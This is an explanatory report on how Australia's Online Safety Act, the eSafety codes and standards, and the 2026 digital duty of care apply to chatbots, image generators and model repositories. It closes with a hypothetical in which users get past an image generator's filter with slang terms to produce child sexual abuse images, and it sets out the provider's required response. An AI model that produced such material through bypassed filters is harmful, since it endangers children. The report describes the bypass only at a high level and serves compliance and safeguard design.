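# Australia's online safety law and what it requires of generative AI services

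## What is Australia's online safety regime, and how did it come to cover AI?

Australia regulates chatbots, image generators and AI-written search results mainly through the Online Safety Act 2021, a federal law about harmful material online. Its regulator is the eSafety Commissioner, and "eSafety" commonly refers to both the Commissioner and her office. The Act sorts material into classes by how harmful it is and online services into types, and eSafety holds each type of service to rules about each class of material. A company whose model can generate such material falls under those rules, much as a company that hosts it does.

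On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a law that would replace much of this structure with a single "digital duty of care". The older rules still apply. Under the government's September 2026 draft, they would remain in force until 12 months after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act.

### The regulator

The office began in 2015 as a commissioner for children's online safety, set up under the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Its remit then widened from children to the whole population, according to ZDNet's *Inman Grant's reappointment as eSafety commissioner comes with new powers*. The 2021 Act, which took effect on 23 January 2022, added to its powers again. The Commissioner is an independent statutory office holder, meaning that an Act of Parliament creates the post and gives it its own powers.

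Julie Inman Grant has held the job for nearly all of that time. ZDNet dates her first appointment to 2016, but the minister who reappointed her in January 2022 gave the year as 2017 (Fletcher, 2022, *eSafety Commissioner Reappointed*). The government directory lists her current term as ending on 15 January 2027 (*eSafety Commissioner*). In a statement marking ten years in the role, she asked for stronger powers to examine independently how platforms and AI systems work, arguing that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards are effective (summarised in Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

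The office itself may also change around the time she leaves. On 19 October 2026 McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, called her the outgoing Commissioner and reported that a committee could take over enforcement once the duty of care is in place. It is unclear how firm this plan is. Under the September draft, a single Commissioner issues notices and summons witnesses, and the main wire report of the bill's passage does not mention a committee. The committee is best treated as a proposal unless the text of the new Act shows otherwise.

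### The classes of material

The Act recognises two classes of regulated material and borrows their definitions from the National Classification Scheme, the system that gives Australian films and computer games their age ratings. Class 1 is material that the scheme would refuse to classify at all. Class 2 is mostly lawful for adults but restricted for children. The finer divisions came later, when the industry associations that drafted the first codes adopted sub-categories. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) sets them out, and an ordinary example of each might look like this:

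- Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation, material that advocates terrorism, and extreme crime or violence. A mass shooter's manifesto urging others to copy the attack belongs here.
- Class 1B covers other crime and violence, and drug material, where nothing justifies the treatment. An example is a video that teaches viewers to cook methamphetamine.
- Class 1C is pornography that depicts specific fetish practices which the classification scheme refuses even for adults.
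- Class 2A is pornography showing actual sex between consenting adults, the staple of a commercial pornography site.
- Class 2B is realistically simulated sex and other "high-impact" content, such as a film rated for over-18s because of prolonged, detailed gore. It also includes high-impact treatment of themes like suicide.

Several of these depend on context, which under the guidance includes whether the material has literary, artistic or educational merit, or serves a medical, legal, social or scientific purpose. A pharmacology lesson and a drug recipe can therefore share many facts but be classified differently. This distinction is awkward for any automated system to make, and a chatbot has to make it each time it composes an answer.

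Class 1C material is refused classification, just as 1A and 1B material is, but the rules group it with lawful adult pornography. This is because eSafety, in a September 2021 position paper, encouraged industry to write its rules in two phases, starting with the material that could do the most harm. The first phase produced the Unlawful Material Codes and Standards, which cover classes 1A and 1B. The second produced the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which cover class 1C and all of class 2 and aim chiefly to keep children away from that material. Older documents call the two sets "Phase 1" and "Phase 2".

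### How AI came within the Act

Parliament passed the Act in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers generative AI because of two features that have little to do with AI.

The definitions apply to material however it was made. According to eSafety's guidance, they cover text, images, audio and video, "whether it is real or fake (including AI-generated content)". They therefore include a sexual image of a child whether someone photographed it or a model generated it, and they apply to a chatbot's text as well as to images.

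The other is that the Act has a residual category, the designated internet service, for websites and apps that are neither social media nor messaging services. eSafety's guidance lists among its examples services that use machine learning models to let users generate material. Parliament did not have to amend the Act to bring such services in, because they were already inside a category built to catch whatever the others missed. (Some AI products belong to other categories, search engines above all.)

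The rules under the Act have since become more explicit about AI. The 2024 standard for designated internet services has a category for high-impact generative AI services, meaning those that could be used to generate the most serious material. eSafety's guidance also has an appendix for AI providers. The government has described AI chatbots as one of the kinds of service the duty of care covers.

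### How an industry code is made

Industry associations drafted much of the detail that binds AI companies, because the Act requires eSafety to first ask industry to write a code for the material in question. The associations draft the code and consult the public. The Commissioner then decides whether the draft gives "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. If she is satisfied, she may register it, and from its start date every company in that section of the industry must follow it, including companies that did not help draft it.

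If the eSafety Commissioner is not satisfied with a code written by industry, she may impose a standard instead, which eSafety writes itself. Standards are legislative instruments, a form of law made under an Act, so they go before Parliament, which can strike them down. eSafety points out in a statement on the process that codes do not face this scrutiny.

Codes and standards are also enforced differently. eSafety can go to court as soon as a company breaches a standard, but when a company breaches a code, eSafety normally first directs it to comply, and a penalty follows only if the company ignores the direction. So a company has some reason to prefer a code even where the requirements are much the same.

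This procedure runs separately for each section of the online industry, and the Act names eight:

- social media services
- "relevant electronic services", which include messaging, email and online games
- designated internet services
- search engines
- app stores
- hosting services
- internet providers
- makers and suppliers of equipment such as phones and consoles

In the first phase, the Commissioner rejected the draft codes for relevant electronic services and designated internet services and wrote standards for both instead. The other six industry sections got codes. In the second phase, industry submitted nine draft codes. The Commissioner first approved the three for search engines, enterprise hosting and internet carriage, and decided on the other six later. The second phase ended with a code for every section.

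As a result, a company's legal duties for AI depend on the product, even when the underlying model is the same. Suppose a company offers a general chatbot and also puts AI-written answers at the top of its search engine. If the chatbot is a designated internet service, eSafety's own standard governs how the company handles child abuse material in the chatbot, and an industry code governs how it handles pornography. For the search engine, industry codes govern both.

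There is a reasonable case for writing separate rules for each section of the online industry. An internet provider cannot do what a search engine can, and eSafety has argued that companies at every point between a user and a piece of content have an opportunity to protect children. The codes and standards also set outcomes but let providers choose the technology, which leaves some room to cover new products. But the scheme works less well for products that do not fit clearly into one section, as is often the case with AI.

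### The layers of rules

The codes and standards are the most detailed part of the regime, which also includes older schemes for individual items of content. Under these schemes, a person complains and eSafety can order a service to take the item down. They cover cyber-bullying of children, intimate images shared without consent, serious abuse of adults, and illegal content. By contrast, eSafety generally enforces the codes and standards against failures in how a service's systems work, and only rarely over a single incident.

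The regime also includes the Basic Online Safety Expectations, in which the minister sets out what services should do, and the social media minimum age, which requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Parliament left open what those steps should be. Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that the bill did not say which age-checking technology platforms might use and gave eSafety the job of writing guidelines.

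| Layer | Date | Who wrote it | Does it bind? | Does it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and removal schemes | January 2022 in their present form | Parliament | Yes, once eSafety gives a notice | Yes; the September draft widens them |
| Basic Online Safety Expectations | 2022 | The communications minister | No, but eSafety can compel reports on them | No; the duty of care replaces them |
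| Unlawful Material Codes and Standards | Codes in force from December 2023, standards from December 2024 | Industry associations (codes); eSafety (standards) | Yes | Until 12 months after royal assent, under the September draft |
| Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force in stages, December 2025 and March 2026 | Industry associations | Yes | Until 12 months after royal assent, under the September draft |
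| Social media minimum age | Enacted December 2024, in force 10 December 2025 | Parliament, with guidelines by eSafety | Yes | Yes |
| Digital duty of care | Passed 25 November 2026 | Parliament | Not yet | It is the replacement, starting 12 months after royal assent under the September draft |

The last column depends heavily on the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), an exposure draft published for comment in September. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the final dates could differ.

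The draft's repeal schedule removes the division of the Act that deals with codes and standards, but leaves in place references to eSafety's other powers under the same part. Elsewhere, the draft retains notices that order search engines to delete links. An AI company should therefore expect eSafety to keep its takedown powers after the codes end. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes the repeal sound wider by describing the new regime as replacing the existing online content scheme, together with the Expectations.

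The draft would expand those powers from the day after royal assent, before its other changes take effect. One change directly affects AI. Existing notices cover specific material, such as a particular image. The draft would also let eSafety act against an app or website designed or used mainly to generate fake nude material. eSafety could order an app store or search engine to remove the app, or links to it, within 24 hours.

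### Timeline to December 2026

- 2015: Australia introduces its first online safety framework and appoints a children's commissioner.
- 23 January 2022: The Online Safety Act 2021 takes effect.
- December 2023: The first Unlawful Material Codes come into force. The standards follow a year later.
- 10 December 2024: Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) receives royal assent. Platforms get a year to prepare.
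- 10 December 2025: The minimum age takes effect. The first Age-Restricted Material Codes start later that month and the rest in March 2026.
- 14 April 2026: The government responds to an independent review of the Act, a date recorded in the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the issues paper that followed in May. The review had concluded that the framework was no longer keeping pace with changes online, as the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) relates.
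- 1 July 2026: The House of Representatives passes a separate bill to strengthen enforcement of the minimum age, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026). A Senate committee backs it in August.
- 8 September 2026: The government publishes the duty of care draft and allows two weeks for comment.
- October 2026: The government introduces the duty of care bill. A Senate committee reports on it in November.
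- 24 November 2026: The government strikes a deal with the Greens, whose votes it needs in the Senate. Their amendments raise the maximum penalty.
- 25 November 2026: Parliament passes the bill, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House.
- 5 December 2026: Royal assent remains unconfirmed.

Press reports differ on whether the legislation is already law. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that it "became law" in the House, while Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, calls it a "pending law" on the same day. Smalley's wording is more accurate, since a bill that has passed both houses still needs the Governor-General's assent. The draft's timetable runs from the date of assent, so assent in mid-December 2026 would bring in the duty,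 and end the codes and standards, in mid-December 2027. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the legislation if his party wins the 2028 election. On that timetable, the duty would have been in force for only some months before the vote.

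## Which generative AI services are covered?

Almost any generative AI product that people in Australia can use online falls into one of the Act's eight sections of industry. Most standalone chatbots and image generators are designated internet services. It is usually harder to decide whether a service also belongs to one of the stricter categories for AI. Providers make both decisions themselves, but eSafety can demand to see their risk assessments and reasons.

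This section starts with the categories in the codes and standards, which are already binding. The digital duty of care will have its own list of services when it takes effect.

### How to sort a service

A company classifies each of its services separately. Each service has one set of rules for unlawful material and another for age-restricted material. If a service fits several definitions, its main purpose generally determines which one applies, according to *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the eSafety Commissioner's guidance for industry.

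When it is unclear whether two features are one service or two, the company considers whether they have separate sign-ups and terms, whether users reach them through the same app or website, and how closely their functions connect. An image generator with its own app and accounts is probably a separate service, while a "create image" button in a social feed probably is not.

The names of some of the eight sections do not make clear what those sections cover. Social media services include discussion forums and review sites, and relevant electronic services include dating apps. A search box that covers only a platform's own content is not a search engine, and downloads from third-party websites do not count as app distribution. A hosting service stores material in Australia, while online file storage that users manage themselves is a designated internet service.

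A chatbot is not a chat service, because its user is writing to a model and not to another person. An image generator that only returns pictures to the person who asked for them is not a social network. Neither is mainly a way of searching the web, so both fall into the residual category, designated internet services.

Messaging is an exception to the main-purpose rule. Any service that meets the definition of a relevant electronic service must follow eSafety's standard on unlawful material for those services, whatever its main purpose, and cannot be a designated internet service.

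### The AI-specific definitions

A high-impact generative AI service is a designated internet service that meets two conditions. It "uses machine learning models to enable an end-user to produce material", and it is "capable of being used to generate relevant high impact material". The two sets of rules share this structure but disagree about what high-impact material is. They also sort AI services differently in other ways:

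| | Unlawful material | Age-restricted material |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as high-impact material | Material that Australian classifiers would refuse to classify or would rate X18+ (actual sex between adults); for publications, the equivalent categories | Pornography, high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence |
| High-impact generative AI service | A category of its own, with no risk tier | A category of its own; the provider assesses its risk or accepts the highest tier |
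| Model distribution platform | A category of its own, with no risk tier | A category of its own; the guidance is inconsistent about whether it needs a risk assessment |
| Enterprise service | Lowest risk tier; includes upstream model developers | Lowest risk tier |
| AI companion chatbot feature | No separate category | A category in the social media and messaging codes |

The standard on unlawful material counts X18+ material, even though it is lawful for adults. A generator of ordinary adult pornography therefore falls into the high-impact category even if nobody has used it to make anything illegal. The reason is presumably that a model that will produce explicit images of adults is more likely to produce them of children. Material rated R18+, such as high-impact nudity, does not count.

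A service can be high-impact under only one set of rules. For example, a story-writing chatbot that refuses all sexual requests but writes violence gory enough for an R18+ rating may fall into the category for age-restricted material but not the one for unlawful material.

The guidance describes a model distribution platform as a platform that distributes open-source models. The usual example is a repository of downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

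An AI companion chatbot feature, as legally defined, must be part of a social media service or a relevant electronic service, such as a messaging service. It must let users produce material with machine learning and be "designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversations". It must also be able to generate the kinds of material on the age-restricted list, with more than an immaterial risk of doing so. A standalone companion app is usually neither type of service, so it falls outside this definition and is classified like any other chatbot.

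### What takes a service out of the high-impact category

A provider leaves the high-impact category if the risk of its service generating high-impact material is "immaterial". A companion feature leaves its category under the same test. A risk is immaterial if its consequences would be insignificant or if it is very unlikely to occur, but the eSafety Commissioner considers the consequences almost always significant, so in practice only the likelihood matters.

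A ban in the terms of service is not enough, because eSafety says that even general-purpose services with clear prohibitions typically carry some risk that people will get around the safeguards. For a general-purpose model, it expects training data, prompts and outputs to be checked with tools that match known material and classifiers that detect new material. It rates the risk higher for services tuned to produce such material, like "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of people. Interactive services such as virtual girlfriend apps are also more likely to be high-risk.

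The guidance gives no figure for "very low" likelihood, and whether a popular service meets that standard depends on whether likelihood is measured per user or across all users. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 requests. Any one user is very unlikely to see a failure, but a service that handles ten million requests a day would have about a hundred failures daily. The guidance refers to the likelihood of this happening "on the service", which suggests counting across all users. On that reading, few large general-purpose assistants could be confident of leaving the category.

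The provider of a generative AI service outside the category must still assess the service's risk as an ordinary designated internet service and follow the rules for its tier. The tiers run from 1, the highest risk, to 3. AI features that might produce material up to an R18+ rating point towards Tier 2, and a risk of anything more serious points towards Tier 1. A provider whose service falls between two tiers should choose the higher-risk one.

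### Providers outside Australia

The codes and standards protect people in Australia who use a service, wherever its provider is based, so a foreign company whose chatbot is open to Australians has the same duties as an Australian one. The Age-Restricted Material Codes cover everyone in Australia, including tourists, while the social media minimum age applies only to account holders who ordinarily live there.

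A few rules depend on where a provider operates. The hosting rules cover only material stored in Australia, and an older scheme for restricting access to R18+ material covers only services provided from Australia.

Small foreign services get no general exemption for having few Australian users. For some messaging services, fewer than 500,000 monthly users in Australia is one sign of low risk, but the guidance's risk factors for designated internet services include no such number. Whether eSafety can make a company with no Australian assets pay a penalty is a separate question of enforcement.

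### Six hard cases

A **general assistant** is a chatbot that drafts emails, writes code and answers questions. Its users talk to a model and not to each other, so it is neither a social network nor a messaging service. If web search is only one of its many functions, search is not its main purpose, and it is therefore a designated internet service. Whether it is also high-impact depends on its safeguards, and the provider has to apply that test twice, once for each list of material.

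Adding group chats between users could change which rules apply to the assistant, even though the feature is unrelated to the model. On the guidance's wording, the assistant might then meet the definition of a relevant electronic service and move to the messaging rules, unless the group chats count as a separate service. If it moved, the high-impact category would no longer apply, because that category exists only for designated internet services. This would do little to reduce the company's obligations, since the messaging standard puts its fullest obligations on communication services.

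A standalone companion app that offers a simulated girlfriend or friend is also a designated internet service. Given what eSafety says about interactive services, it will probably be high-impact unless strong controls make the risk immaterial. If a social network or messaging app offers the same companion as a feature, the definition of an AI companion chatbot feature applies instead. Emotional dependence is not a criterion for either category, so a companion that reliably refuses sexual, violent and self-harm content could fall outside both even if a child became very attached to it.

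**An image generator inside a social network** takes the network's category unless the generator is a separate service. For unlawful material, the network follows the social media code, or eSafety's messaging standard if it also has direct messages. For age-restricted material, it follows the code for social media and a companion code for any messaging features.

It is less clear whether the generator triggers the extra rules for companion chatbots. In one passage of its guidance, eSafety describes those rules as applying to social media and messaging services with built-in generative AI. But the definition in the codes requires a feature that simulates personal relationships, and a tool that only makes pictures does not simulate them. The codes are binding, while the guidance explains them, so the better reading is that the generator falls outside the companion rules. This result is strange,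 because the same generator, with the same weak safeguards, would be a high-impact generative AI service if it had its own website.

**A developer that sells only API access** lets other companies' software send requests to its model. eSafety treats upstream model developers like this as enterprise services, which are in the lowest risk tier of the standard on unlawful material. The stricter category applies to the company that offers the model to the public. If a customer builds a nudify app on the API, the customer runs the high-impact service.

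This division makes sense when the customer is a business that controls its own product, but less so when anyone with a credit card can open an account and send prompts directly, since that person looks much like an ordinary user. If the developer also offers a public chatbot, it must classify that chatbot separately.

**A repository of open weights** is a model distribution platform under both sets of rules. For age-restricted material, the guidance lists such platforms both among services that must assess their risk and among services with no risk tier, so a cautious operator would do the assessment. If the repository also lets visitors run models in their browsers, that function may itself be a high-impact generative AI service. A developer does not become a model distribution platform by uploading a model to one.

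Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them offline on their own computer is not providing an online service, and no company handles the prompts. None of the eight sections describes that activity. The rules do apply to the repository that supplied the weights or the app store that supplied the program, and they apply again if the user posts the results. Whether they cover a company's packaged app is less clear, because designated internet services include apps. Any part of the app that sends prompts to a server is an online service.

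Models whose weights users can download are the largest gap in the present scheme. The safeguards eSafety expects for prompts and outputs depend on a provider standing between the user and the model. Once a user has downloaded the weights, only measures taken before release, such as filtering the training data, stay in place without the user's cooperation.

### What the duty of care's wording adds

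The Australian Government's September draft applies the duty of care to every type of service the Act already regulates and adds a new type for AI in section 25A(1)(j). The new type covers services that let users "generate material by means of artificial intelligence" and share that material through another listed service, such as a social network, a website or an internet connection.

The AI provision does not extend the law's coverage in most of the six cases. The assistant, the companion app and the API are already designated internet services, and the image generator is already part of a social network. The repository is also covered, although the AI provision would apply to it only if visitors could generate something there.

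The provision could matter for software that generates material on a user's own device, such as a photo app that makes fake images entirely on the phone and has a button for posting them. Today, it is arguable whether the app's generating function is an online service. Under the draft, the company selling the app could still argue that it sells a product and not a "service", but it could no longer rely on the generation happening offline. The provision would do little about a person running bare model weights, because there may be no service and nobody else in control of one.

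The sharing condition is ambiguous. It may require a built-in way to share, or it may be enough that users can copy the output and send it, which is true of nearly any AI tool on a connected device. The list of sharing services includes internet providers, which favours the broader reading.

The draft would make a larger change for AI companies by ending the codes and standards. The high-impact category and its "immaterial risk" exception exist only there, so both would disappear. API developers would also lose their automatic place in the lowest tier. The draft places the duty on whoever provides a service and on whoever can exercise day-to-day control of it, so a developer with enough control over a customer's app might share responsibility for it. The minister could exempt services that pose little risk or that few people in Australia use.

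One House amendment, made before the bill passed, bears directly on companion apps. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that services would have to protect children from chatbots built to imitate a close emotional bond and to make users rely on them instead of on other people. The amendment would cover well-filtered companion apps that can fall outside the present categories, but it would not ban children from using chatbots.

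The law as passed still covers chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. It is not yet confirmed that the sharing condition survived in its September form. The draft's section numbers are not a reliable guide to the final Act, because the Senate committee's November report places the list of material harmful to children in section 25E, while the draft had it in 25D. Until a company can check the AI provision in the final Act, it should not assume that removing a share button would take its product outside the duty.

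## What must AI services do about child abuse and terrorist material?

A high-impact generative AI service must prevent people from using it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It must also check its training data, prompts and outputs for child abuse material and report any new material it finds. Platforms that distribute models have lighter duties, which mostly concern what they do after learning that someone has misused a model.

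These duties come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect on 22 December 2024. The Federal Register of Legislation lists it as lapsing on 1 October 2034, but the September draft of the duty of care would end it 12 months after royal assent.

The standard covers a great many services. Nottingham, who wrote a guide to the draft for website operators, said the answer to whether it covered a given service was "yes, even that one". Most websites, such as ordinary shops and news sites, have almost nothing to do, but high-impact AI services have some of the longest lists of duties.

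### The material that triggers the duties

Material can count as child sexual exploitation material even if no real child is involved, as long as the person depicted appears to be a child or is described as one, as in an explicit story about a 12-year-old.

Pro-terror material encourages a terrorist act, gives instructions for one, or praises one in a way that creates a substantial risk that someone will commit another. Material that is reasonably part of public discussion, debate, entertainment or satire is exempt. A chatbot can therefore explain why a group bombed a railway station, but it should not write a recruitment leaflet for the group.

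Some duties apply only to "known" child sexual abuse material, a much narrower category. These are images that an expert body has verified and recorded in a shared database, such as the one run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Companies usually find them by hash matching, which computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with those in the database. A newly generated image isn't in any database, so hash matching can catch known images that users upload to an image generator but not new ones that the generator produces.

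### Assessing risk before launch and before changes

A company must assess a new service's risks in the six months before the service opens to Australians. Companies that were already operating had until 22 June 2025. Qualified staff must carry out the assessment using a written method, and they must consider how the service may change and the risk from AI-generated material.

High-impact AI services and model distribution platforms are exempt from this first assessment, because the standard already gives each a fixed set of duties that a risk score would not change. In practice, the launch assessment applies to AI companies that classify themselves as outside the high-impact category.

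Before making a "material change" to a service, every provider, even one otherwise exempt, must do a risk assessment unless the change will not increase the risk. The standard does not define "material change". Adding photo editing or loosening a filter would surely count, and switching to a more capable image model probably would too.

Before making a material change, a high-impact AI service must also work out which safety features would best reduce the risk and build them in, even if the change makes the service safer. It must notify eSafety when it decides to add or remove a feature, unless it reasonably believes that the risk of high-impact material will not rise significantly.

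### Terms of use and complaints

The terms of use must forbid users from generating, seeking or storing class 1A and 1B material. They must also let the company suspend users, close accounts and delete child exploitation or pro-terror material. If eSafety sues over a failure to enforce the terms, the company must produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate.

The clause on enforcing the terms seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to the term about "community standards", while the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) refers to the term that bans illegal material. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because another clause requires the company to act on child exploitation and pro-terror material whether or not anyone has broken the terms.

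Users must have an easy way to report material that the service generated or could generate. The company must acknowledge each report promptly, investigate it unless it is frivolous or eSafety is already looking into the matter, and tell the user the outcome. If someone complains that a high-impact service is breaching the standard and is unhappy with the response, the company must refer the complaint to eSafety.

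### Detection, blocking and warnings

A high-impact AI service must detect and remove known child abuse and pro-terror material. In the explanatory statement, the eSafety Commissioner acknowledges that a generator might produce only new material, and accepts that a company can comply by checking what users submit. For an image editor, that means comparing uploaded photos with known material. A chatbot that accepts only text has no images to check, but it may still receive known terrorist manifestos.

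The main AI provision is section 22(3), which deals with new material too. At a minimum, a high-impact service must:

- prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- regularly review and test its models for the risk of such misuse
- promptly adjust the models and add safeguards after a review or test
- make its outputs distinguishable as AI-generated, for example by embedding a marker of their origin
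- show a prominent warning about the risks and criminality to Australians who look for child abuse images
- attach information about reporting or support services to anything it generates from terms associated with child exploitation
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it

The duty to mark outputs covers everything the model makes, including harmless material. Marking probably helps police who find an abuse image tell more quickly whether there is a real child to rescue. The explanatory statement warns that the links to reporting services could bring police a large number of reports about unmarked AI images, so it advises companies to develop the information with law enforcement.

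The first item on the list is the hardest to satisfy, because no known filter stops every harmful prompt. It is better read as requiring a company to have a system capable of preventing this material and to keep repairing that system. Read literally, "prevent" would put a company in breach the first time a harmful prompt got through, but the next two items require companies to keep testing their models and "reducing" misuse, which would make little sense if the law assumed perfect prevention. eSafety's general policy of pursuing systemic failures also supports the less literal reading, though no court ruling on record confirms it.

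A note to the section also makes allowance for companies that adapt another developer's model. If such a company cannot inspect the training data or change the code, it can rely on the measures within its control, such as filtering prompts and outputs.

This leaves a gap in the rules for training data. A developer that only supplies models to other businesses is an enterprise service, which is in the lowest tier and has none of the section 22 duties. The business that offers the model to the public has a duty to check training data, but often cannot see that data. So the standard may not require anyone to check the data behind a widely used model unless its developer also offers a high-impact service.

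### What a model distribution platform must do

The operator of a repository of downloadable models cannot see the prompts that people run on their own computers, so its duties concern the models it hosts and what it learns about their use.

| Duty | High-impact generative AI service | Model distribution platform |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before a material change that could increase risk | The same |
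| Terms of use | Ban illegal material | The same; uploaders must also have taken appropriate steps to minimise misuse of their models |
| Matching against known material | Yes | No specific duty |
| Deterring and disrupting misuse | Yes, including the seven AI measures | Yes, but without the seven AI measures |
| After learning of misuse | Remove the material, stop further generation and deal with the account | The same, and take action over the model |
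| Reporting abuse material to police or expert bodies | Yes | Yes |
| User reports and complaints | Yes; refers some unresolved complaints to eSafety | Yes, with no duty to refer them |
| Spending on safety development | Yes, with a million or more monthly users in Australia | No |

According to the eSafety Commissioner's explanatory statement, a model repository's duty to act covers how people use a model after downloading it. If a child protection group tells a repository that people are downloading one of its models and using it to make abuse images, the repository must act. The statement gives limiting access to the model as an example. Users must also be able to report material made with a hosted model.

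Limiting access will not recover copies that people have already downloaded. The clause about uploaders could do more because it applies before a model spreads, but it only requires the platform to include a term in a contract and enforce it after learning of a breach. The platform does not have to test each upload. However, it has a general duty to deter and disrupt misuse "effectively", and eSafety could argue that this includes screening models whose descriptions advertise their purpose.

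Some platforms also let visitors run models in the browser. For unlawful material, a note to the definition excludes these platforms from the category of high-impact generative AI services. This is hard to justify, since a platform that runs the model has access to the prompts and outputs, just as an image generator does.

A laboratory that publishes only its own weights on its own website is not a model distribution platform, because the definition requires that users can upload models.

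### Chatbots inside messaging apps and games

A chatbot that is part of a messaging app, dating service or multiplayer game falls under a different standard, the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). It has similar rules on terms of use, known child abuse images, reports to police and safety spending. It also requires the main types of service to deter and disrupt attempts to "create" child exploitation or pro-terror material, which would include asking a built-in chatbot for such material.

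But the standard's section on deterrence has no equivalent of the seven AI measures and does not require the service to mark AI outputs or check training data. AI appears in the standard mainly as something to consider in risk assessments and, for services with at least a million monthly users in Australia, in safety development programs.

The gap is widest for games in which players cannot send each other links, images or videos. The eSafety Commissioner's messaging standard treats these games as low-risk because strangers have few ways to share material through them. Their developers have to report abuse material they become aware of, but the deterrence duty does not apply. If a developer adds a character that generates its own dialogue, the game itself can produce such material, even though players still cannot share much. The developer would have to assess the risk before adding the character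 if this was a material change that could increase the risk.

### What "technically feasible" and "reasonably practicable" excuse

A company does not have to use a particular system to detect known material if doing so is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable. The eSafety Commissioner's guidance treats anything current technology can do as technically feasible, whatever the cost.

A measure is "reasonably practicable" if a reasonable company in the same position would take it after weighing the expense and difficulty against the risk to users and the likely benefit. A start-up with few users and little risk of harm might be excused from building hash matching straight away. A large image-editing service would struggle to justify the same delay, because matching tools are widely available.

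An excused company must still take "appropriate alternative action", such as warning messages or better reporting tools, and eSafety can require it to explain its choice.

The excuse does not apply to the duty to deter and disrupt misuse, or to the seven AI measures. Under the general deterrence duty, a company can argue that a technology is not "appropriate", a test that includes proportionality. It can also cite its lack of control over someone else's model. But it cannot avoid the duty to prevent abusive outputs just by showing that prevention is expensive.

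A high-impact AI service that averaged a million or more monthly users in Australia over the previous calendar year must run a yearly development program for safety. The standard sets no dollar amount, but spending on the program must match the service's functions and number of users. The program can include research, better detection tools and support for child protection groups.

### The dispute over encryption

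The argument over scanning began with the two draft codes that eSafety refused to register in May 2023. In a statement that November, *eSafety welcomes feedback on draft industry standards to tackle online child sexual*, the eSafety Commissioner said the codes lacked a strong commitment to find and remove known child abuse images. eSafety's replacement standards included a duty to detect these images.

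Matching images is difficult for services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. The company must either weaken the encryption or scan each image on the user's device before encrypting it. The usual objection to scanning on devices is that someone could later use the scanner to look for other material, such as political speech, or that attackers could exploit it.

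The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, replied that eSafety was not requiring companies to break encryption or design weaknesses into their services, but that encryption could not be "a free pass to do nothing". She made two main points:

- PhotoDNA, a Microsoft matching tool, looks only for known images and wrongly flags one in 50 billion.
- WhatsApp encrypts its messages but scans profile pictures and group names, and its various measures lead to a million reports of child exploitation a year.

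The WhatsApp example is the stronger of the two because it shows that a company can do a good deal without reading messages. PhotoDNA's accuracy does not address the objection that a scanner on every phone might be used for other purposes.

eSafety received 51 written submissions on the two drafts and made the final standards in June 2024. They put the Commissioner's assurance into law. A company need not use a detection system that would build a "systemic weakness" into its service, create a new ability to decrypt messages, or make the encryption less effective. It must take alternative action instead.

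This wording protects encrypted messages fairly well, but it does not mention scanning on devices. To rely on the exemption, a company would have to show that such scanning creates a systemic weakness or makes its encryption less effective. The eSafety Commissioner's explanatory statement adds that a weakness must be "actual, not merely theoretical".

The exemption will rarely help an AI company. A chatbot's provider usually has to read a prompt on its own servers to answer it, so the conversation is not hidden from the provider.

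AI users also get less privacy because high-impact AI services must automatically detect child sexual abuse material in prompts and outputs, including new images and written descriptions. The duties to detect known material are narrower, and the explanatory statement says they do not require companies to scan for anything unverified. Classifiers identify new images and written descriptions less reliably than hash matching identifies known images, and the explanatory statement recommends human review and a right of appeal for tools of this kind.

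### An example: prompts that get past the filter

Suppose a high-impact image generator receives a user report that certain slang terms get past its filter. Staff check the logs and find that three accounts in Australia have used the terms to make sexual images of children, which are now in the users' online galleries. The standard does not number the company's duties, but their deadlines and purposes suggest this order:

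1. **Check for a child in immediate danger.** If an image appears to be evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia, the company must report it to the police as soon as practicable. An edited photo of a real child, posted with a threat, could qualify.
2. **Remove the images and stop more from being made.** The company must take the images out of the galleries as soon as practicable, keeping any evidence that the law requires it to preserve. It must also make sure that the service no longer generates them. Blocking the slang terms may be enough at first, but if variations still work, it may have to switch off the feature.
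3. **Notify an expert body.** The images are new, so the company must report them to an organisation such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as practicable.
4. **Deal with the accounts.** It must close the account of anyone who has repeatedly broken the ban, or who shared the images intending harm, and keep that person from opening another. A single breach without malice need not lead to closure.
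5. **Fix the underlying weakness.** The company must promptly adjust the model or its safeguards, and it should test for similar terms as well as the ones in the report. If the repair is a material change, it must first consider which safety features would work best. It need not do a new risk assessment if the repair will not increase the risk.
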